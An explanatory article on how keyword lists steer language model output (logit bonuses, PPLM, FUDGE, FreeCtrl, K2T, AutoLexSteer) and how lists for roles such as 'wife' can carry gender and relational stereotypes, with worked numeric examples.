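# Keyword lists for controlling generated text, and the stereotypes they can carry

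## What does it mean to control text with a list of words?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its users usually want text with a particular property, which researchers call an attribute, such as a sports topic, a cheerful tone or the voice of somebody's boss. One simple way to get it is to list words that stand for the attribute and make the model favour them. *FreeCtrl* (2024), a method of this sort, gathers keywords related to an attribute such as "sports" from dictionaries, word-association databases or ChatGPT. Few people would object to a list for "sports". A list for "wife" is harder, because some of the words that come to mind follow from what a wife is, and others from what people believe wives are like.

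### How a model picks the next word

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model uses the prompt and the text written so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definition, which raises the number e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results.

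p(token) = e^logit(token) ÷ sum of e^logit over the whole vocabulary

The results add up to one, and none of them is exactly zero. The program draws a token at random according to these probabilities (this is called sampling), adds it to the text and starts the next round. Before drawing, most programs remove the least likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, top-p keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and min-p drops tokens whose probability is below a threshold.

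In an invented example, a text has reached "On Sunday my wife was", and only three continuations are possible: "cooking" and "reading", each with a logit of 2, and "welding", with a logit of 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 47%, 47% and 6%. Adding 1 to the logit of "cooking" only raises its probability to about 70% and lowers "reading" to 26% and "welding" to 4%. "Reading" loses almost half its probability even though its logit is unchanged, because the probabilities must add up to one. The addition is repeated at every later step. *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the probability of a whole text as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a small change at each token can have a large effect over a whole page.

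A keyword list is made of words, but a model generates text in tokens, which are sometimes only parts of words. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "catatonic", which a model may split into "cat" and "atonic". Banning the token "cat" to block "catatonic" also blocks every other word that starts with that token.

### Soft and hard control

Liang and colleagues describe controlled generation as ordinary generation with an added condition, such as "positive in tone", so that each token depends on that condition as well as on the tokens before it. They sort the conditions into two groups. Content control, or hard control, fixes the form or vocabulary of the text: its length, its format, and words it must include or avoid. Attribute control, or soft control, aims at something more abstract, such as sentiment, style or topic, and leaves the wording open.

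A hard word list requires particular words to appear, while a soft list only makes them likelier. A hard list for "wife" might require "anniversary" in every text. A soft list would make "anniversary" and related words likelier, but a text could contain none of them as long as it still read as being about a wife. Anyone can measure hard control by checking whether the required words appear. In *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025), methods that use a simpler statistical model to look ahead met their keyword constraints 100% of the time, against 47.0% to 98.8% for earlier methods. Soft control can't be measured this way, because a person or another model has to judge whether the text has the intended attribute.

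The same list can serve for either kind. Paech and colleagues built a program that checks for listed words and phrases as a model generates text. When one appears, the program returns to the point where that word or phrase began, multiplies the probability of its first token by 10^(−10s), and samples again. The user sets s between 0 and 1. At 1, the rule is a ban. At lower settings, the program generally suppresses a word like "tapestry" but allows it when the prompt asks for an essay about tapestries.

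The attributes used to control text can include the relationship between speakers. In *From Natural Alignment to Conditional Controllability in Multimodal Dialogue*, Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) labelled 54,700 dialogue clips by the speakers' relationship, their way of interacting and the emotional tone, in order to control generated dialogue. Commands and questioning went mostly with workplace relationships, and banter with intimate ones. Jin and colleagues think this suggests that the data resemble real social life. But the clips come from films and television series, so the pattern may reflect how screenwriters imagine bosses and lovers as much as how people really talk.

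### Wife, husband and spouse

The words "wife", "husband" and "spouse" make a useful running example because their meanings differ so little. A wife is a female spouse and a husband is a male spouse. Whatever follows from being a spouse therefore belongs on all three lists, and the lists for "wife" and "husband" should need only a word or two more, for gender. If they differ by much else, the difference comes from something other than the definitions. *AI Will Always Love You* (Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz, 2025) makes a similar comparison using prompts instead of lists, telling models to adopt the identity of the user's wife, husband, girlfriend, boyfriend or, neutrally, partner.

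The twelve candidate words below are sorted mostly by whether somebody could be a wife (or a husband) without what the word describes. The sorting is not based on a survey.

| Word | Nearest kind | Ground for dispute |
|---|---|---|
| married | defining, all three lists | "ex-wife", "common-law wife" |
| spouse | defining, "wife" and "husband" | hardly any |
| woman | defining, "wife" | hardly any |
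| husband | often treated as defining for "wife" | a wife's spouse may be a woman |
| wedding | frequent nearby | many marriages begin with one |
| anniversary | frequent nearby | only the married have a wedding anniversary |
| kids | frequent nearby | a stereotype if only the "wife" list has it |
| house | frequent nearby | the same |
| honey | frequent nearby | parents say it to children too |
| cooking | stereotyped, "wife" | housework does divide by gender |
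| dutiful | stereotyped, "wife" | some traditions count it as part of the role |
| breadwinner | stereotyped, "husband" | true of many husbands |

A defining word follows from what a role means. "Married" is a defining word for a wife, so "a wife who has never married anyone" is close to a contradiction. A stereotyped word comes from a common belief about people in the role, such as the belief that wives cook, but "a wife who never cooks" is an ordinary description. Other words fall between these two types and merely appear often in the same texts as the role.

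Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, made a closely related distinction between words tied to women or men by definition, such as "waitress", and words tied to them by stereotype, such as "sewing". They asked US crowd workers for words of both kinds. They were studying gender in word embeddings (lists of numbers that place words of similar use close together), so their work is relevant to sorting words but not to what a list does to a model. For a working list, they pulled every word whose dictionary definition mentioned a term like "female", "son" or "wife", then went through the results by hand and kept 218. The list includes "wife" and "husband" but not "spouse" or "breadwinner". It also includes "housewife" and "handyman", which are hard to sort because they are gendered by definition and also carry stereotypes. Bolukbasi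 and colleagues call the choice of words subjective and advise fitting it to the application.

Their crowd workers didn't agree either. Ten people judged each pair of words that the embedding had matched to "she" and "he". Nine called sewing and carpentry a stereotype. For hairdresser and barber, six called the pair appropriate and five called it a stereotype, so at least one person gave it both labels.

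Putting "husband" on a list for "wife" assumes that every wife has a husband, even though it seems like the safest word to include. This assumption already causes errors in models. *On the Influence of Gender and Race in Romantic Relationship Prediction* (2024) describes a conversation between two spouses that the model Llama2-7B labels romantic when the speakers have a man's and a woman's name, but non-romantic when both have names of the same gender.

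Words that only appear often near a topic bring a different problem, because some of them are there by chance in the particular texts used. In *Subversive Characters and Stereotyping Readers* (2024), the words most distinctive of dialogue that a model had classified as parent to child included "kids", "house" and "honey", but also "debate" and "stay". "Debate" has nothing to do with parenthood and presumably comes from what a few characters happened to talk about.

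The main dispute is over "cooking" on a list for "wife". *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) cites research showing that gender strongly shapes how husbands and wives divide the housework, and that this has changed little over time. "Cooking" may well be accurate as an average, but it isn't part of what "wife" means, and a list applies it to every wife in every text, including those who can't cook.

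It also follows that a word's kind depends on which lists include it. "Kids" reflects the fact that married people often have children when it appears on all three lists, but it implies that raising them is the wife's job when it appears only on the "wife" list.

### Three kinds of stereotype, and the harm

A gendered stereotype is a belief about women or men in general. *EuroGEST* (2025) compared three language models across European languages and found that the strongest stereotypes about women were that they are beautiful, empathetic and neat. An occupational stereotype is a belief about who does a job or what the people in it are like. For example, the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues examined completed "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse". A relational stereotype is a belief about how a person should behave because of their relationship to someone else. One example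 in *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), which deals with German, is that a wife should be obliging and dutiful towards her husband.

Relational stereotypes are easy to miss, since they may appear only when both people are in the scene. In *From Individuals to Interactions*, Xu and Wang (2025) asked models that take both images and text to write about one character alone and about a man and a woman together. The gender gap in warm language was larger for the pairs. A check that tests "wife" alone could therefore pass a list that produces stereotyped text when the scene also includes a husband.

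The harm has two parts. The first is narrowness, meaning that people in a role get a small set of traits and activities. *Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025), which studies South Asian biases in generated stories, found that married Hindu men were associated with words like "love" and "happy", while divorced and widowed women were associated with "lose" and "home". The effect is not always large. Xu and Wang measured how often a character had both good and bad traits. Women had this mix less often than men in all six models, but the correlation with gender never exceeded 0.07. Women were also more often the main character.

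The second part is repetition. A novelist may write a dutiful wife once, but a model may write her for everyone who asks. Models do repeat themselves across outputs. In 2,000 pieces of fiction from the model Gemma 3 12B, Paech and colleagues found the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as in human text. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, worry about repetition in career advice. They had 500 US adults rate how strongly 25 job terms, such as parental leave or stock options, were associated with a breadwinner or a caregiver. When four models set priorities for otherwise identical men and women, the more a term suggested caregiving, the less weight it tended to get for men, a strong correlation of −0.71. Many of the individual effects were modest, but Born and colleagues are concerned about small biases repeated "across millions of interactions".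 They say that showing later effects on careers would take behavioural and long-term evidence.

These experiments gave models a prompt without a keyword list, so they show the default output that a list would modify. That output doesn't always match the expected stereotype. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), people surveyed linked cooking and playing with children to women, and models asked directly gave similar answers. But when the same models wrote stories about those tasks, they tended to make the protagonist a man. A stereotype in the list can therefore be the opposite of the model's skew, so one shouldn't be inferred from the other.

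### Where people use word lists today

The simplest way to use a list is to put it in the prompt. Zaib and Alhazmi (2026), in *From Instruction to Output*, give the example of asking for a paragraph on web accessibility that must include "tactile graphics", "screen reader" and "access barrier". This requires no access to the model's internals, so anyone with a chat window can do it.

Lists also act as decoding rules, which change the probabilities while the model writes. Cohen and colleagues note that major hosted services document a setting that adds a fixed amount to the logits of chosen tokens, as in the "cooking" example above. Paech and colleagues ran their program with as many as 8,000 unwanted patterns at once.

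Training labels are a more loosely related method. Developers put a code such as "Horror" in front of each training text, and the model learns what tends to follow it. CTRL, an early model that Liang and colleagues describe, worked this way, and *Conversational Control with Ontologies for Large Language Models* (2026) still treats attaching a code to the prompt as the most straightforward way to impose a constraint. The model in effect learns a word list from the labeled texts, so nobody has to write one.

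The newest use is in steering vectors, directions that a program adds to a model's internal activations to shift what it writes. The term first described a way to make a model reproduce one exact sentence. According to *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), people now commonly use such vectors to steer towards a concept or attribute. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) builds its vectors from lists of clues that point to a word. For example, "money, finance, teller, account" points to "bank", and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" to "treasury". The vector is the average difference between the model's internal states for the bank clues and the treasury clues, so the effects of the shared clues should largely cancel, leaving those of the distinguishing ones.

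Wang and colleagues tried fifteen target words, none of them a family role, so we can only guess what would happen with "wife" and "husband". "Married" and "wedding" would cancel out because they fit both words, and the filters, which remove near-synonyms of the target word, could remove "spouse". That would leave words that distinguish a wife from a husband, and the stereotype that wives do the cooking would make "cooking" a strong candidate.

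## How are keyword lists built?

The source of the candidate words and the rule for keeping or dropping them determine whether "cooking" ends up on a list for "wife". In 2019 researchers made both choices by hand. By September 2026 a program could do nearly all of the work, using the same language model to write and check the words. Researchers developed these methods mostly with topics such as sports and nouns such as "bank", so applying them to "wife" takes some guesswork.

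### Lists chosen by hand

In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) steered an existing model towards a topic using only a list of words, without further training. Their system, PPLM, had lists for seven topics: science, the military, law, computers, space, politics and religion. They curated the words from lists on the website Enchanted Learning, but give no rule for which words they kept.

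The lists differ greatly in size and care. The one for space has 18 words, such as "planet", "astronaut" and "meteor", and nearly all are plainly about space. The one for religion has about 230. It includes "gospel", "mosque" and "prayer", but also "keen", "privacy", "query", "tests" and "watch". It names Buddhism, Christianity and Judaism but not Islam or Hinduism. It also includes "politics", as well as "family", "father" and "marriage", so a topic list can unintentionally bring in words about relationships.

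Some entries look like accidents. The lists are alphabetical, but "culture" comes between "political" and "politics", "warrant" follows "bench", and "crime" follows "capital". Presumably the original entries were "political culture", "bench warrant" and "capital crime", and a person or program split them, leaving "culture" as a political word by itself. "Imports" is on the politics list twice. PPLM adds up the probabilities of the listed words, so it would count "imports" twice unless the program removed duplicates.

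The lists still worked, partly because PPLM also made related words more likely, even when they were not on the lists. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) reused all seven lists to compare their own control method, also called FUDGE, with PPLM. They changed only the capitalisation, putting ordinary nouns in lower case, which affected only the religion list. This matters because models often have different tokens for "Faith" and "faith", so a capitalised list can favour the wrong form of a word. They kept everything else, including the duplicate "imports". Reusing a list makes it fairer to compare two methods, but it also means that nobody re-examines the choice of words.

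Yang and Klein did need new lists to measure success. If they had counted the original words in the output, a model could have scored well by repeating them. So for each word on a list, a program looked up the nearest word in GloVe, a set of word embeddings, and skipped any candidate that contained a listed word or was part of one. This rule excludes most plurals. The program measured nearness by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two words' vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

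The nearest words to the space list include "cosmonaut", "lunar" and "interstellar", but also "actress", which Yang and Klein trace to "star". The legal list produced "pants", presumably from "suit", and the computer list produced "cake", presumably from "cookie". GloVe has one vector for each spelling, so every sense of "suit" shares the same one. The capitalised version of the religion list produced "Kombat", probably from "Mortal" (the video game Mortal Kombat), and "TransCanada", probably from "Keystone" (the oil pipeline). Yang and Klein think the lists still represent their topics overall, which seems fair when the words are only counted. In a steering list the same mistakes would matter more, because the program would push the model towards writing "pants".

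The religion list also gained "Mother", probably because it was the nearest word to "Father". Words for paired roles appear in much the same sentences, so their vectors tend to be close. Extending a list for "wife" in the same way could easily add "husband", and with it the assumption that every wife has a husband.

### Collecting widely, then filtering

Eighteen words are few for a topic, and choosing hundreds by hand is slow. *FreeCtrl* instead collects words in bulk and then removes the poor ones with a formula. It names four possible sources: ChatGPT; WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning and links the groups; ConceptNet, a similar network of general knowledge; and RelatedWords, a website that suggests associated words. In the experiments, the topic words came from RelatedWords, and the positive and negative words came from AFINN, a sentiment word list that Finn Årup Nielsen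 published in 2011. Each attribute ended up with 200 to 300 keywords, more than ten times as many as PPLM had for space.

The filter gives each candidate word a score:

G(z) = r(z, a) × (|A| − 1) ÷ sum of r(z, b) over the other attributes b

Here z is the word, a is the attribute it is meant for, A is the set of all attributes in use and |A| is how many there are. The function r is cosine similarity. G is the word's similarity to its own attribute divided by its average similarity to the other attributes, which is the sum divided by |A| − 1. The program removes words that score below 1.0. The idea comes partly from TF-IDF, a search engine formula that favours words common in one document and rare in the rest.

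The numbers below are invented. They are for four candidates for a "sports" list when "politics" is the only other attribute, so |A| − 1 is 1.

| Candidate | Similarity to "sports" | Similarity to "politics" | G | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| champion | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2.00 | kept |
| campaign | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | removed |
| race | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.91 | removed |
| teapot | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.50 | kept |

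The filter handles "champion" and "campaign" as one would hope, but "race" falls just short of the sports list because elections are races too. Suppose the user adds two more attributes, business and technology, and "race" has similarities of 0.25 and 0.21 to them. The three rivals now add up to 0.90, and the score for sports becomes 0.40 × 3 ÷ 0.90, or 1.33. This puts "race" back on the sports list, even though its similarity to sports has not changed. It also passes for politics, with 0.44 × 3 ÷ 0.86, or 1.53. A word cannot pass for both when there are only two attributes, because its score for one is then the inverse of its score for the other. Adding attributes dilutes the effect of a single strong rival, so words that two of the attributes share pass the filter more easily.

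"Teapot" shows a different weakness. It has almost nothing to do with sports, but it has even less to do with politics, and the formula looks only at the ratio. The filter tests whether a word is distinctive, and it relies on the earlier collecting step to make sure that the word is relevant at all. That's a reasonable division of labour if the candidates come from a good source. It is riskier with a source that returns a long tail of loose associations. (The ratio also makes little sense if the similarities are negative, which cosines can be.)

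For "wife", the choice of other attributes would matter even more. If the attributes are "wife", "husband" and "spouse", then "married" fits all three about equally and scores close to 1, so tiny differences between the vectors decide whether it stays on the list. If the attributes are "wife", "boss" and "friend", "married" should easily stay on the list for "wife", even though the formula is the same.

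How much the filter improves the results is unknown. *FreeCtrl* describes it only briefly and refers readers to an earlier method, KPT, for the details. The ablation tests in *FreeCtrl*, in which the researchers removed or altered parts of the system to see what got worse, covered the steps that run during and after generation but not the word filter.

Some of the published keywords suggest that a person should still read the finished list. Most of the attributes in *FreeCtrl* are topics or sentiments, but its appendix also gives keywords for "American" and "Asian", the closest it comes to describing people. Those for "American" are "America", "us", "Trump", "bush" and "American". In lower case, "us" is also a pronoun and "bush" a plant. Four of the five keywords for "Asian" are countries. These are words for places and politicians, so they might well make a text mention America or Japan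 without much changing how it portrays an American or Asian character.

### Letting a language model write the list

AutoLexSteer, the method of Wang and colleagues, always builds lists in pairs because it starts from what distinguishes a word from its neighbours, whereas the nearest-word lists and the *FreeCtrl* lists start from what is associated with a word.

Wang and colleagues started with 15 common English nouns as target words. They required each to have one dominant sense in WordNet, which avoids most of the ambiguity of words like "star" and "suit". A program then searched WordNet within two steps of each target for broader terms, narrower terms, other members of the same category and parts of the same whole. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated each candidate from 1 to 5 on three questions: whether it belongs to the same area of meaning as the target, whether it is more than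 a synonym, and whether a player in a guessing game might confuse the two. This left 8 to 13 neighbours for each target. For "bank", they used "treasury", "lender", "brokerage", "exchange" and "fund".

GPT-4o then receives the target, one neighbour and the WordNet definitions of both, and writes two lists of clues. Two or three clues must fit both words, and another four or five must fit only one of them. It may not use either word or a simple variant, and the two lists should be alike in style, length and difficulty. One result for "bank" and "treasury" looks like this:

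| Shared clues | Only for "bank" | Only for "treasury" |
|---|---|---|
| money, finance, institution | deposit, teller, mortgage, account | bonds, reserve, fiscal, government |

The shared clues keep both lists on the subject of finance. GPT-4o writes 500 such pairs of lists for each pair of words, in 50 batches of ten. Some are bound to be flawed or repetitive, so the program passes them through four filters.

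**Fixed rules.** A simple program drops a pair if any clue gives the answer away, as "bank" does in the list "deposit, teller, bank, branch". It also drops pairs that contain empty words such as "thing" or "place", from a hand-compiled list of 28. Pairs whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens are dropped too, because a steering vector built from them could reflect length as well as meaning. These rules remove about 18% of the pairs. They don't seem to have worked perfectly, since "idea" is one of the 28 empty words but is a shared clue in Wang and colleagues' printed example for "belief" and "opinion".

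Another fixed rule removes near-synonyms, meaning clues whose WordNet similarity to either word is above 0.7. Wang and colleagues define this similarity as 1 ÷ (1 + d), where d is the number of steps between two senses in WordNet. The possible values are therefore 1, 0.5, 0.33 and so on, with none between 0.5 and 1, so a limit of 0.7 removes only words that share a sense with the target. A wife is a kind of spouse, so "spouse" is presumably one step from "wife". It would score 0.5 and pass this rule, though GPT-4o could still reject it at the next stage. But Wang and colleagues also give "belief" and "trust" a similarity of 0.86, which their formula can't produce, so perhaps the program used another measure.

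GPT-4o then answers six yes-or-no questions about each pair, three times over. For example, it checks that "money" fits both a bank and a treasury, that "teller" fits a bank but not a treasury, and that "bonds" fits a treasury but not a bank. The pair passes only if every answer is favourable. Repeating the questions helps catch random errors, but it is less effective against errors GPT-4o makes consistently, because the same model wrote the clues.

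The program tests the lists on the model to be steered, because clues that work for GPT-4o are useless if that model doesn't represent them differently. It turns each list into a guessing prompt, feeds it to the model and records the internal state at the last token. It then trains a simple classifier on 80% of these states to tell "bank" lists from "treasury" lists, and tests it on the remaining 20%. The classifier must reach an AUC of at least 0.70, meaning that, given one random list of each kind, it would rank the "bank" list as more bank-like at least 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Concrete words such as "bank" and "clinic" passed easily, while abstract ones such as "luck" and "ambiguity" generally scored lower. A classifier needs many lists to learn from, and Wang and colleagues don't explain how its overall score determines which individual pairs to drop.

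**Removing repeats.** Finally, the program merges pairs whose target lists share more than 85% of their tokens. Otherwise, a clue combination that GPT-4o produced often would count many times in the average.

About 130 of the 500 pairs remain. Wang and colleagues also removed each filter in turn and had GPT-4o rate the steered text on a scale from 0 to 2. Without the classifier test, the average fell from 1.28 to 0.84, by far the largest drop. Without the merging of repeats, it fell only to 1.26. The classifier test was the most useful filter, and it relies on the internals of the model being steered, which dictionaries and human readers can't examine. No other filter requires this access, so users of hosted models would have to manage without the classifier test.

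Wang and colleagues describe the process as fully automated, and for ordinary nouns it mostly is, apart from the 28 empty words and the various thresholds. It was less automatic for behaviour. To steer a model towards honesty, they picked the contrasting words "sycophantic", "hedge" and "sidestep" by hand. They also switched off the near-synonym rule because it was removing good clues such as "truthful". About 165 pairs per contrast were left. "Wife" is a noun, but asking for a character who behaves like a wife is closer to asking for a behaviour, so roles like this might need similar adjustments. The method also works only in languages that have a resource like WordNet.

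The choice of neighbour matters as much here as the choice of rival attributes does in *FreeCtrl*. "Married" cancels out when the neighbour is "husband", but it is one of the best distinguishing clues when the neighbour is "girlfriend". With "mother" as the neighbour, the distinguishing clues might be "wedding" and "anniversary", and "kids" would move to the other list. Wang and colleagues partly address this by averaging the vectors from five neighbours, which should weaken whatever is peculiar to any one of them. A person or a WordNet search still has to pick the five.

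### Relationship labels in dialogue research

Researchers who generate conversations have dealt with roles such as wife and boss more directly, but with labels rather than keyword lists. In *Conversation Chronicles*, Jang, Boo and Kim (2023) had ChatGPT write 200,000 episodes of five conversations each. They listed ten relationships they considered typical of daily life, such as "Husband and Wife", "Parent and Child" and "Employee and Boss". For each episode, they gave ChatGPT a description of the events and had it choose the most suitable relationship only from this list. They then prompted it to write a conversation about those events between, for example, a husband and wife.

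The phrase "Husband and Wife" is the only description of the role. Nobody wrote down what spouses talk about or how they address each other, so ChatGPT filled that in from what it had learned. The conversations do seem to fit their labels. Human raters who read 5,000 episodes gave them an average of 4.40 out of 5 for keeping to the relationship. Jang and colleagues also trained a smaller model, ReBot, on the data, with the label as part of its input. When a user complained about difficult homework, the label "Classmates" led ReBot to suggest asking the teacher, while "Parents and Child" led it to offer comfort, though nobody had chosen the words for either reply.

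It can also restrict what the conversations are about. The ten labels include no friends, siblings or unmarried couples, and the only label for a married couple is "Husband and Wife". "Classmates" makes up 33% of the episodes and "Neighbors" 25%, compared with 6.7% for "Husband and Wife" and 2.4% for "Employee and Boss". Perhaps many of those classmates and neighbours are friends, and ChatGPT had no better label to choose.

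Jin and colleagues used broader categories for MM-DIA, their dataset of film and television dialogue. Each category has a short explanation and some typical labels:

| Category | Typical labels |
|---|---|
| Workplace | colleague, boss, manager, coworker, client |
| Friends | buddy, pal, companion, mate, peer |
| Intimate | boyfriend, girlfriend, partner, spouse, fiancé |
| Family | mother, father, sibling, uncle, cousin |
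| Adversarial | enemy, opponent, rival, antagonist, competitor |
| Individual | solo, loner, isolated, monologue |
| Social | teacher, doctor, neighbor, stranger, host, customer |
| Authority | king, judge, mayor, president, general |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the relationships using each clip's video, audio and subtitles. Two people then checked 100 clips and gave the labels for relationship, way of interacting and emotional tone a combined score of 4.76 out of 5 for completeness. The categories overlap. Jin and colleagues define family as ties of blood or marriage, which should include a spouse, but they put "spouse" under intimate relationships. Similarly, a boss has authority but is in the workplace category.

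The right-hand column names the people who belong to each category, not the words that a text about them should favour, so it isn't a set of keyword lists. A program that used "mother, father, sibling, uncle, cousin" as keywords would probably produce text that mentions relatives a lot. It wouldn't necessarily sound like a mother speaking, since mothers don't usually say "mother" and "cousin" much. A useful list for the role would need words for what mothers do and say, and people disagree about those words.

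PPLM, FUDGE, *FreeCtrl* and AutoLexSteer don't provide a list for a family or romantic role either. The closest is "teacher", one of AutoLexSteer's 15 targets. It's an occupation, but also one side of a relationship, and "Student and Teacher" is one of the ten labels in *Conversation Chronicles*. Wang and colleagues contrasted "teacher" with "tutor", "instructor", "mentor", "educator" and "lecturer", so the clues that survive should capture how a teacher differs from a tutor but reveal little about how a teacher treats a student. Capturing that would probably require contrasting "teacher" with "student". The WordNet search is unlikely to find this contrast because it follows categories and parts, not ties between people. It should get from "wife" to "husband", but only because both are kinds of spouse.

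## How does a list change what the model writes?

The simplest way to apply a list is to add a bonus to the logits of the listed words, which changes only the last step of generation. Other methods act earlier, in the prompt or inside the model, and also affect words that aren't on the list. For a role like "wife", the choice of method determines whether leaving "cooking" off the list is enough to keep cooking out of the text.

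### Adding a bonus to the listed words

If a program adds 2 to the logit of every word on a list, the probability that the next word comes from the list can rise from 6% to about 32%. Softmax raises e to the power of each logit, so adding 2 multiplies the weight of each listed word by e², or about 7.39. If the listed words start with a combined weight of 6 and all other words with 94, the listed words' weight rises to 6 × 7.39, or about 44.3, while the others stay at 94. The listed words then have 44.3 of a total of 138.3, which is about 32%.

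The effect adds up quickly over several tokens. If ten steps in a row were like this one, the chance of getting at least one listed word would rise from 46% to 98%. The effect also depends on the word's starting share. The same bonus raises a share of 0.1% to only 0.7%, but a share of 50% to 88%. This helps keep out words that make no sense in the sentence, since they start near zero and mostly stay there. The result is also sensitive to the size of the bonus, as a bonus of 4 would have raised the 6% to 78%.

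Every unlisted word, whether "spouse" or "carburettor", loses the same fraction of its probability, about 28% in this example. Listed words stay in the same proportion to one another. If "kids" was 50 times as likely as "anniversary" before the bonus, it still is afterwards, so words that were already likely get most of the added probability.

A fixed bonus can easily make a text worse. Yang and Klein tried one on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, with the seven topic lists from PPLM. Even after they tuned the size of the bonus, the model often just repeated the listed words. Human raters gave these texts 2.50 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.21 for texts from Yang and Klein's own method.

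A more recent version, described in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026), is more selective about which words get the bonus. It starts with texts that people have labelled, for example as polite, neutral or impolite. A program scores each token by how much more often it appears in the polite texts than in the rest, and lowers the scores of rare tokens, which could look polite by chance. At each step of generation, the program takes the tokens to which the model already gives the highest probabilities, picks those with the highest politeness scores and adds the same bonus to each. A polite word that doesn't fit the sentence therefore gets no bonus. However, the program always picks a set number of tokens, even when none of the candidates is especially polite.

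In a test on reading level, a bonus of 1.5 worked best. GPT-4o classified 84.5% of the texts from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model as having the requested level, compared with 37.1% when the researchers only asked for the level in the prompt. Guessing among the three levels would give about 33%. But the Llama models were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, so prompting was at a disadvantage.

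### Raising words with similar meanings

K2T, short for Keyword2Text, gives part of the bonus to words that are not on the list at all. Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021), in *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, define its rule for a keyword w and a possible next word y as follows:

new score(y) = log p(y) + λ × max(0, cosine similarity of y and w)

λ sets the strength of the bonus, and the similarity comes from GloVe word embeddings. The keyword has a similarity of 1 and gets the full bonus. Other words get a share in proportion to their similarity, and the "max" prevents words with negative similarity from losing points. The example below uses invented similarities for the keyword "wife" and a λ of 5.

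| Next word | Similarity to "wife" | Bonus | Weight multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| wife | 1.0 | 5.0 | 148 |
| husband | 0.7 | 3.5 | 33 |
| wedding | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12 |
| cooking | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| carburettor | −0.1 | 0 | 1 |

When the list contains only "wife", K2T also makes "cooking" more likely, because the two words' vectors are fairly close. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that word embeddings carry gender stereotypes, so K2T can pass these stereotypes into the text even when the only listed word is harmless.

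With several keywords, K2T uses each word's similarity to the closest keyword that has not yet appeared. When Pascual and colleagues instead added up the similarities to all the keywords, repeats made up 30.0% of the text's four-word sequences, compared with 3.5% under the usual rule.

They then tested whether the similar words help. GPT-2 had to write 90 tokens containing five unrelated keywords, such as "guide", "jump", "eight", "row" and "settle". Without steering, it used 0.6% of the keywords.

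| Strength (λ) | Keywords used, bonus for keywords only | Keywords used, bonus for similar words too |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4% | 12.2% |
| 10 | 52.0% | 72.6% |
| 20 | 84.4% | 95.1% |

Making words similar to the keyword more likely probably helps by creating a context in which the keyword fits. At the highest strength, it also cut the share of four-word sequences that were repeated from 33.0% to 13.4%. Somebody who stops doing this because they worry about stereotypes will therefore lose some control over the text.

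K2T can also turn soft control into hard control. In this mode, λ grows as the text gets longer. If only enough space remains for the missing keywords, the program forces them in.

### Shifting the model's internal state

PPLM makes listed words likelier by changing how the model represents the text so far. As a model like GPT-2 reads or writes, it stores a set of numbers for each token and uses them to predict later tokens. These are part of its activations, the temporary values it computes for a particular text, as opposed to the permanent parameters it learned in training. PPLM leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the stored activations before each new token:

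1. The model computes the probabilities of the next token as usual. PPLM adds up those of the listed words and takes the logarithm. Dathathri and colleagues use this as the attribute score: log p(attribute) = log(sum of p(word) over the list). If the listed words hold 6%, the score is −2.81, and if they hold 32%, it is −1.14.
2. PPLM computes the gradient of the score, which gives, for every stored number, whether a small increase would raise or lower the score, and by how much.
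3. It moves the stored numbers a little in the direction that raises the score. With word lists, it does this three times per token.
4. The model computes the probabilities again from the shifted numbers, and the program draws a token.

Without a limit, this process soon produces nonsense that scores well. PPLM therefore includes a penalty in the gradient based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the steered probabilities have moved from the original ones. It also blends the two sets. For most topics, it raises the steered probability to the power 0.9 and the original to the power 0.1, then multiplies them and rescales the results to add up to one. Before rescaling, a word with a steered probability of 40% and an original probability of 1% ends up with about 28%. If the original probability was one in a million, the result is about 11%.

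Dathathri and colleagues wanted a listed word to appear somewhere in the passage, not at every step. So PPLM makes smaller changes to the stored numbers where the listed words are unlikely, and changes them only for the five most recent tokens.

The method was tested on a GPT-2 model with 345 million parameters, using seven topics and 20 neutral openings such as "The issue focused on", which gave 420 samples per variant. Three raters compared each pair of samples without knowing which method had produced which sample.

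| Method | On topic | Fluency (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without steering | 11.1% | 3.60 |
| GPT-2, choosing the best-scoring samples | 15.8% | 3.68 |
| PPLM | 46.9% | 3.39 |
| PPLM, choosing the best-scoring samples | 51.7% | 3.52 |
| Weighted decoding | 35.7% | 3.48 |

The second and fourth rows use reranking, which generates ten samples and keeps the three with the highest attribute scores. This helps only a little because hardly any of the samples are on topic. Weighted decoding multiplies the probability of each listed word by 11, equivalent to adding about 2.4 to its logit, and samples from the five most likely tokens.

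PPLM's advantage over weighted decoding is smaller than it looks in the table. The raters judged weighted decoding in a separate round, in which PPLM with reranking scored 47.8%, so the gap was about 12 points. For space, PPLM with reranking reached 45.0% and weighted decoding 10.0%, but weighted decoding was ahead for law, with 63.3% against 40.6%, and slightly ahead for the military. The military list has well over a hundred words and the space list only 18, so a long list did not guarantee success.

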